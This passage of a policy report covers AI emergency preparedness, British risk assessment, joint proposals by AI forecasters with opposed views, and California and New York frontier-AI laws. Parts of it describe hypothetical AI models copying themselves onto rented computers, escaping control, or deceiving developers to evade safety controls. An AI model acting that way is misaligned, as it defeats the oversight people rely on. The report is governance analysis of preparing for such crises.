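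This method suits AI badly, partly because it looks only a few years ahead. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says officials estimate the chance of an attack over the next two years and the chance of an accident or natural hazard over the next five. Even five years is short for a danger that grows. If experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.1% over the next five years and 10% over the next twenty, it would receive the lowest of the five likelihood scores, which covers everything below 0.2%. The astronomer Lord Rees made a similar point about engineered pandemics and cyberattacks in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), arguing that two-year estimates are not enough when threats may rise every year and that the government should plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

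The register also leaves out very improbable events. Its scenarios describe the worst plausible version of each risk after officials have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". Mengesha and colleagues report that the classified assessment also omits risks expected less than once in 100,000 years. They rely on sources from 2018 and 2021, so this cutoff may have changed. If it still applies, a risk just above the cutoff would get the same score as one nearly 40 times as likely.

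A deeper problem is that somebody has to estimate the likelihood, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, there are no past cases to base an estimate on. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* drew on interviews with twelve civil servants and concluded that the assessment gave too little attention to risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, one that causes harm gradually, like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include an AI system escaping human control. Jarvis (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the science department's own AI risk register covers such scenarios. Officials have therefore considered these scenarios, but outside the main register that emergency planners use.

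The system is more flexible than this suggests. Departments have to show how AI could worsen the emergencies already on the list, such as cyberattacks, and the government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials are reviewing the method, partly so they can consider several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the findings starting in 2027.

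COVID showed that a high ranking can also mislead. Pandemic influenza topped the UK list from 2008 to 2020, but planners prepared for one version of a pandemic and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

### Choosing capabilities without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government should be able to do, using capability-based planning, a method common in defence and homeland security. A planner collects very different scenarios, identifies what each would require of the government, and gives priority to abilities that many of them need. It draws on decision making under deep uncertainty, a field that has also shaped bank supervision and Dutch flood protection. The method's appeal is that officials can work out who would notice if an AI model copied itself onto rented computers today, which agency would take charge, and what legal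 power they would need to stop it, even though nobody can reliably say whether an unreleased model will do this within five years.

The choice of scenarios can bias the rest of the planning. In the 2000s, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) derived its list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. The researchers try to make their own bias visible by filling in a grid that describes each of four classes of threat with three yes-or-no questions.

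| Threat class | The three questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised? Is access concentrated? |
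| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Four classes and three yes-or-no questions allow 32 possible scenarios. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations are apparently empty. Where several stories fitted one combination, the researchers kept the most severe, because they wanted variety and severity rather than likelihood. The choice of classes and questions can still be biased, but critics can see those choices and dispute them.

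A capability in this method is an action paired with a target, such as cutting off (the action) an AI system's deployment (the target). The researchers listed 65. For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?

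The rater also scores effectiveness and harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3. A side-effect score of 1 means the action does no harm beyond the money and effort it takes. A score of 3 means the harm lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

A decision rule then uses the ratings to rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one meets the rule's conditions.

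| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The scenario needs it, it is at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
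| Worst case only | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

Suppose officials respond to the model that copies itself onto rented computers by shutting those computers down. In this invented rating, the shutdown ends the crisis (effectiveness 3) but also disconnects many innocent customers (side effects 2), and nothing else would have worked. It counts under the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules. It does not count under the do-no-harm rule, and it counts under the worst-case rule only if the escape threatened humanity's existence. Two ministers who disagree about risk can apply different rules to the same ratings and see whether their priorities differ.

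"No-regret" usually describes a measure worth its cost under any forecast, but it has a looser meaning here. A capability can top the no-regret ranking without helping in every scenario, and it may significantly harm outsiders when officials use it. The ratings estimate how widely a capability would help but leave out the cost of building it, so a finance ministry would still need to compare the two.

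### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. They did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of experts.

Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The researchers tentatively infer that a government could begin with these measures before it settles its attitude to risk. Coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends one, so the results differed under the decisive-only rule. There, institutional mobilisation met the conditions in 4% of scenarios (about one), while cutting off an AI system's deployment met them in 32% (about nine), the highest figure.

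The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it appears. Four of the five count any capability that is at least partly effective, so they tend to rank capabilities similarly whatever the raters decide. The fifth, the decisive-only rule, sets a higher standard and produced a different ranking.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In the hardest, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them might fail altogether. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities. The researchers also estimated how often a scenario required something a competent government could not improvise. This was true of 62% of the ratings for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do part of the work.

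Raters found nine of the 13 capabilities useful in scenarios that did not threaten humanity's existence. The other four were needed only in the very worst scenarios, and all involved containment by cutting off computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. These are close to the emergency powers that Winter and Bullock left out. If the result holds up, the measures that skeptics can most easily accept would help in most AI crises but would not be enough in the worst ones, which people worried about AI fear most.

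The researchers call their results "arguably underpowered" and put little weight on the specific ranking. If no government has ever taken an action, a rating of its effectiveness is an informed guess. Another team would have drawn a different grid, and giving every scenario equal weight is also a choice. A complete exercise would need thousands of judgements, which language models might help to make once someone has checked the models against experts. The method can show what a government should hold, but not when to invest in it.

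The researchers compared their crisis scenarios with five possible versions of 2030 that the British government published in June 2026. Officials built these from uncertainties about AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Every crisis scenario was possible in at least two of the five worlds, which the researchers take as a sign that the demand for these capabilities is robust. But most fit the "Take-off" world better than "Slow Burn", where only about 14% seem to remain possible. Skeptics who expect the slower world therefore have less reason to support building all of the capabilities.

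### What governments know about their own gaps

The pilot assumes a competent government and estimates what a crisis would demand of it. Finding out what a real government lacks requires an audit, and most existing audits cover emergencies in general.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. It describes the national preparedness system, in which officials list threats, estimate their effects, set targets and measure the shortfall. FEMA's own 2023 report found significant gaps in planning, organisation, equipment, training, exercises, capacity and coordination. These gaps predate any AI emergency and would affect the response to one. Mengesha and colleagues note that *AI Emergency Preparedness*, like RAND's work on loss of control and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's on AI security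 incidents, examines one kind of danger in depth and doesn't cover the others.

Britain audits itself more systematically. For the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, the Cabinet Office reviewed all 23 emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the findings. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" but does not list them, because the assessment is internal. Officials test the capabilities against worst-case scenarios for the country's main risks, so the assessment probably misses sudden AI crises, as the register does.

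The House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Are we ready?* (November 2026) that the UK was underprepared and the government apparently complacent. The committee found that plans mostly address one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that trigger one another. In its accompanying announcement, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), it called for regular stress tests across critical industries and a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience.

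Britain already assigns each listed risk to one department, whose responsibilities include planning and response. Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out which capabilities would be needed across departments in an AI crisis. They think the National Capabilities Assessment is currently the only way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency.

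## What have skeptics and the concerned agreed on in writing?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University hosted a workshop where people with opposed forecasts spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years of AI. They included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. To their surprise, they found none. Their predictions for those years largely matched, though they disagreed wildly about the long run. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, brought the two groups together and drafted a joint essay, which they rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

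The essay presents the views of five people: Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on one side, and Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on the other. Of its eleven points, the first five are mostly predictions and the last six concern policy. None of the five gave up a forecast to reach agreement. Two months earlier, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that mixing the two worldviews risked producing an inconsistent hodgepodge. They thought agreement on policy mattered more than agreement on beliefs, and that if the two sides couldn't achieve even the easy measures, there was little hope for radical ones. In its 2025 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Futures Project had called them "maybe 75% allies" because both sides wanted transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

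### Which points are readiness and which are rules

The six policy points mix measures that only build government capacity with measures that would bind companies.

| Policy point | What the five writers want | Readiness or binding rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (training AI to act as people intend) is an unsolved problem | Research on alignment, and on ways to control AI that work without it | Readiness, if governments fund the research |
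| AI must not control critical systems | No autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, tech companies or government decisions | A binding rule, if it covers private companies |
| Transparency, audits and reporting | Compulsory disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside researchers | Disclosure needs an information power; compulsory audits would be a binding rule |
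| Government capacity | Officials who can track AI, test models and coordinate defences | Readiness |
| Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | Government help with adoption | Neither |
| No secret intelligence explosion | Officials who watch for rapid, hidden progress, and companies that quickly publish capability trends and safety incidents | Readiness for the watching; disclosure may need an information power |

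An intelligence explosion is a burst of progress that might follow once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Skeptics and people worried about AI disagree about whether one would happen, but both think it would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

The essay goes beyond preparedness in at least two places. The writers say that developers of frontier models "should be required to be transparent" about their safety measures, and that current AI systems should not be allowed to run critical systems on their own. But they don't ask for licences, government approval before release or a pause. A company could comply with everything on the list and still train and sell any model it liked, provided it didn't put the model in sole charge of a critical system.

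Kapoor and Narayanan have since explained which interventions they object to in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A limit on which models a company may release has at least the first two features. A disclosure law passed by Congress restricts companies much less, and Kapoor and Narayanan still list transparency requirements, auditing and protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement.

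The joint essay leaves out most of what a legislator would need to know. It doesn't define frontier developers, or say who would choose the auditors or what penalty a company that stays silent would face. It says that independent auditors "should" evaluate systems during and after training, but not whether the law should require companies to let them in. This is close to Sunstein's looser kind of agreement, in which people accept a principle and leave its application open.

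The five also have different reasons for the points they agree on, and some of these differences could matter later. All of them want society to have defences that work even if alignment fails. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think these defences will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful and that other forms of control can provide much of the protection.

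The ban on AI control of critical systems has a similar gap. The *AI 2027* writers say in a footnote that handing important decisions to AI might make sense one day, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. In a July 2026 conference talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that AI systems owning and running companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if they were perfectly aligned. So the *AI 2027* writers may see the ban as temporary, while Narayanan has reasons to keep it that better safety research wouldn't remove.

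The two sides also give different reasons for building government capacity, though both reasons support hiring the same staff. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments that can react quickly because, they argue, people are bad at predicting AI's social effects. Chatbot companions and the mental health problems associated with them surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation didn't arrive. The AI Futures Project argues that even if dangerous AI were 50 or 100 years away, leaving it to the next generation would repeat the mistakes earlier generations made with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

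### How the shared predictions have aged

The five expected AI to remain mostly a tool before strong AGI, unable to work alone for long periods. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also predicted that in early 2029 the world would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to independently discover new science.

The prediction about working alone became outdated fastest. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in computing fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the claim in AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that the single prompt Google described ran to many thousands of lines, and that the company hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents copied existing software. Even so, they accepted that the experiment added to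 "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. That is a substantial concession from Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted otherwise six months earlier.

The prediction about new science seems to be holding up less well. In his July talk, Narayanan said that AI creativity still lagged far behind people's, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of open mathematical questions. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which are hard to dismiss as narrow exceptions. Whether the prediction has failed depends on how much human guidance the word "independently" allows and whether mathematics counts as science. Narayanan argues more broadly that AI does much better when someone can check the answer. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check,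 which may explain why AI succeeded in mathematics first, but the joint prediction did not exclude mathematics.

A third prediction has held up better. None of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Narayanan's team has since measured reliability separately from accuracy, using four criteria:

- whether an agent gives the same result each time;
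- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings;
- whether it can tell that it has failed;
- whether people can recover from its failures.

An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which is useful because a company can give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it almost useless for automation. Accuracy rose sharply among models that three leading companies released over about two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

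This prediction was also much easier to get right, because saying you wouldn't be surprised by an outcome only means you think it's possible. The five took the same approach to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, calling it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every benchmark the leading companies used in 2025. People with very different forecasts can easily agree on what is possible, so some of the overlap came from the wording.

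The *AI 2027* writers had agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, since their own forecasts weren't much later. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario, published in April 2025, had strong AGI arriving in 2027, at most 32 months or so later. At 70–90% of that speed, it would take roughly 36 to 46 months and arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. This extrapolation is crude, because the pace may change and the scenario itself speeds up towards the end. But it shows how close the scenario's timeline, even when slowed, is to the 2029 date in the prediction its writers signed only a year ago.

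The policy points don't depend much on these predictions. The five chose measures they thought sensible in any future, and wrote that transparency would be beneficial even if AI never improved itself or reached strong AGI. Faster progress doesn't weaken the case for hiring experts or requiring disclosure, but it does make some signatories more likely to think these measures fall short. In the worked example, someone whose estimate of the danger rises far enough moves from favoring readiness to favoring rules.

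### What each side has asked for since

The *AI 2027* side now asks for considerably more. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". In August it published tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at the end of September.

Plan A includes a verifiable deal between the US and China. Its supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, considers who should have real-time access to data centres, who should see companies' algorithmic secrets, and how soon outsiders should learn about experiments and training runs. The joint essay asked companies to publish reports and let auditors in. Inspectors would need much stronger legal powers, and probably a treaty, to watch a data centre closely enough to be confident about what it is doing.

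Kapoor and Narayanan have defended their original position against new critics. Thompson, a journalist who favours limits on what AI companies may sell, called their first essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, but asked what would happen if it was wrong. They replied that people who want officials to have such powers should say what the limits would be. They asked whether officials who may block one dangerous model would also restrict models that anyone can download, or stop researchers from moving between countries. They also think such controls would gain a few months at most, because rivals catch up quickly.

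They prefer to strengthen whatever an attacker might target. Schools, hospitals and power grids could get help finding weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. They are also open to some measures aimed at AI companies. They thought a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release was fairly mild and could give defenders time to prepare.

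Narayanan has somewhat changed his view of how capable AI will become. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task in the economy that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, partly because of unknown risks in leaving it to AI.

In September 2025 he and Kapoor also wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, with AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones still. They added that the field was nowhere close to this. By July 2026 Narayanan thought companies might achieve some version of it in the laboratory, and he defended his framework as correct "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs. But he expected near-term self-improvement mainly to make models faster and more efficient, and he thought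 superintelligence would still run into limits outside the lab, such as the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials of a new medicine often take.

This makes the point about a secret intelligence explosion more important than it may have seemed in 2025. Both sides now treat self-improvement as a real prospect, and both would learn something important from seeing its effects. The joint essay proposed developing metrics that could show early which of the two futures is arriving, and the five said they were already working on them together. Such metrics would need information companies currently hold. As of May 2026, however, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete federal action, even on the measures both sides supported.

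### Other attempts at common ground

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, had earlier tried to reconcile a different pair of feuding groups, the "doomers", who fear catastrophe from advanced AI, and the "ethicists", who work on present harms such as surveillance and poor conditions for data workers. They were both at CSET, had spoken with advocates on each side, and thought several policies could satisfy everyone. They proposed better pay and faster hiring for government experts, and investment in the science of measuring AI, where they thought existing methods were rudimentary and easy for marketing teams to manipulate. They also wanted a public incident-tracking system with investigatory powers, disclosure requirements for high-stakes AI, and clear legal liability for developers of unreasonably dangerous systems.

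Much of that would bind companies. Arnold and Toner suggested, for example, that federal agencies should buy at least some kinds of AI only if an outside auditor had certified it, and that a public body should oversee the auditors, as one already does for the firms that audit listed companies. They hoped to unite two groups that already supported regulation against the technology companies and investors who opposed it, so their coalition did not include regulation skeptics.

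Ball and Kokotajlo came closer to bridging that divide. In October 2024 they wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* together for TIME, though they still disagreed about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Ball was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI. Both were deeply uncertain about where AI was going and worried that only a few companies could see its direction. A public that didn't know what those companies were building might pass foolish laws or fail to pass ones it needed.

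They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

- A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, without explaining how it got there. The government's AI Safety Institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
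- Companies would publish safety cases, which are their arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with trade secrets removed. No regulator would have to approve them.
- Employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection, based on the final text of SB 1047.

The third measure shows how they reached agreement. A safety case that a regulator must approve works much like a licence, while one that a company only has to publish gives outsiders something to criticise. The first measure has a weakness. Each company's own safety plan would determine which capabilities count as major, so a company could disclose less by setting its thresholds higher.

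Before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They were therefore debating how to design such laws, which is further than many regulation skeptics would go. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* counted Ball and Kokotajlo, along with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in a growing coalition for transparency.

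| Measure | Arnold and Toner (August 2024) | TIME (October 2024) | Asterisk (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by AI companies | Required for high-stakes AI | By law or voluntary promise | Required for safety measures |
| More government expertise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information about incidents | Official tracking system | No | Companies should share it |
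| Liability for harm | Yes | No | No |
| No AI control of critical systems | No | No | Yes |

Disclosure is the only measure in all three documents. The TIME article didn't propose more government expertise, which is the core of the preparedness proposal. That isn't evidence that Ball or Kokotajlo opposed it, since their article was about transparency, but the written agreement closest to the regulation skeptics contains little about government capacity. The three documents also aren't independent. Kokotajlo helped write two of them, and the third came from the centre that later hosted the 2025 workshop.

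In a later, more abstract attempt, the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that before humanity can benefit from AI, it needs a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. They hope to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes a similar aim for the organisation's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which looks for shared analysis among people who disagree about timelines and risks.

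A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese translation of the paper. Yuan's (2026) introduction to it, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describes a framework built on human agency and optionality, and singles out its argument that the US and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination. The paper covers a wider dispute than the others, including people who want to race ahead, people who see AI as an existential threat, and rival states. But its five authors all wrote for RAND, and nobody from those camps or governments signed it. Almost anyone can accept a goal such as keeping meaningful control, but agreeing on that goal doesn't settle whether to fund a testing body or sign a treaty.

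None of these writers represented the people who want to stop frontier AI development. Someone who wants to stop it could accept most of the joint essay's policy points as a minimum, but might refuse to endorse the one that welcomes AI's spread through the economy. A strict regulation skeptic like Adam Thierer would probably find that point the easiest to accept and compulsory disclosure among the hardest. Ball's support for disclosure is the best evidence that someone wary of regulation can accept it, but Ball takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. A person who doubts both the forecasts and the regulators would have much less reason to sign, and no such person helped write any of these documents.

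## Has the agreement held when bills were voted on?

Legislators' votes and lobbyists' letters are a harder test than the written agreements, which came from a few people who had set out to find common ground. California and New York have passed laws by wide margins that consist mostly of disclosure and reporting duties, after lawmakers dropped compulsory audits and cut the penalties. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and its members have mostly fought over whether a federal law should override the state ones.

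### The veto and the expert report

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, went well beyond preparedness. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, install a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held companies liable for harm.

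The bill divided people in unexpected ways. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it, while the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). The Assembly, the legislature's lower house, passed it 49–15. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley resisted it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

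In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

Dean Ball, who is wary of regulation, opposed SB 1047 mainly because of its timing. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he explains that he already suspected models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but wasn't confident enough about when. He promised to change his position if models became able to reflect on their work and catch their own mistakes. After using o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, for a few weeks, he decided that they could.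 This changed his mind, and a year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models and outsiders can check it. It supported whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. It argued that existing regulators could use those reports, so the system might not need new powers specific to AI.

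They also argued that good evidence includes simulations, modelling and historical comparisons as well as harm people have already suffered. This mattered because a lawmaker who accepts only past harm as evidence can never justify preparing for a new danger. The group endorsed no particular bill. Yoshua Bengio, who fears catastrophe from advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan both reviewed a draft of its report, though that doesn't mean they endorsed it.

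### California's SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report as the basis for SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations (100 trillion trillion) to train a model. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

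- publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and publish any major change with reasons within 30 days;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

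All covered developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

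A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for this group. The penalty also applies if a company fails to follow its own framework. SB 53 therefore does more than require companies to provide information, whether or not reporting duties count as regulation. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes a reason.

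The law is meant to provide early warning, but its definition of an incident leaves out many near misses, which is a substantial gap. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The developer has to report this even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

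Lawmakers deliberately narrowed several definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 changes lawmakers had made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped compulsory independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, which only the legislature can adopt.

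That last change is awkward for Ball's argument. He criticised SB 1047 for writing a computing-power threshold into law, where it would soon go out of date. SB 53 has such a threshold too, although its revenue test and annual review reduce the problem. Newsom's stated objection doesn't fully explain his change of position, since SB 53 also concentrates on the biggest companies. It seems more likely that he signed it because it contained no release ban, shutdown requirement or new oversight board, and because his advisers had done preparatory work for it.

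The Senate first passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025, with support from all ten Republican senators. At that point it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, called CalCompute. The Assembly then added the publishing and reporting duties, and the amended bill passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The new duties apparently reduced support, but only about 11% of the Assembly members who voted opposed the bill, compared with 23% for SB 1047 the year before.

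SB 53 gives California much more information than capacity to use it. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't carry out the law without extra money. CalCompute also depends on separate funding, and the law only sets up a group to plan it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Lawmakers had by then dropped a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with lawmakers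 to amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies on sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

The amendments moved New York's law closer to California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*; Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

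| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the most duties | Those spending over $100 million on computing power | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
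| Fees on companies to pay for enforcement | No | No | Yes |

New York kept its faster reporting deadline and did more than California to build capacity. From January 2027, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will share its costs. These companies can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement with the office and renewing it every two years. The statement includes details such as the company's owners and contacts, so it works more like a registration than a licence. The department can also consider additional reporting requirements, which gives officials more discretion than SB 53 does.

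The state Senate approved the amendments 58–1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Hochul had already signed the stricter version, and the amendments cut its penalties by 90%, so even a senator who disliked AI regulation had good reason to vote for them. The vote therefore doesn't necessarily show nearly unanimous support for readiness.

### The fight over federal preemption

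A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. In June 2025, as California's experts published their report, Congress was debating the ten-year bar on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill almost unanimously in July. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on preparedness, since they could have opposed the bar because they liked state rules, wanted a federal law first, or thought a budget bill was the wrong place for it.

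President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

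Colorado was under particular pressure over its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take care that automated decisions did not discriminate against people. Both the Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override laws like Colorado's original act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override such laws.

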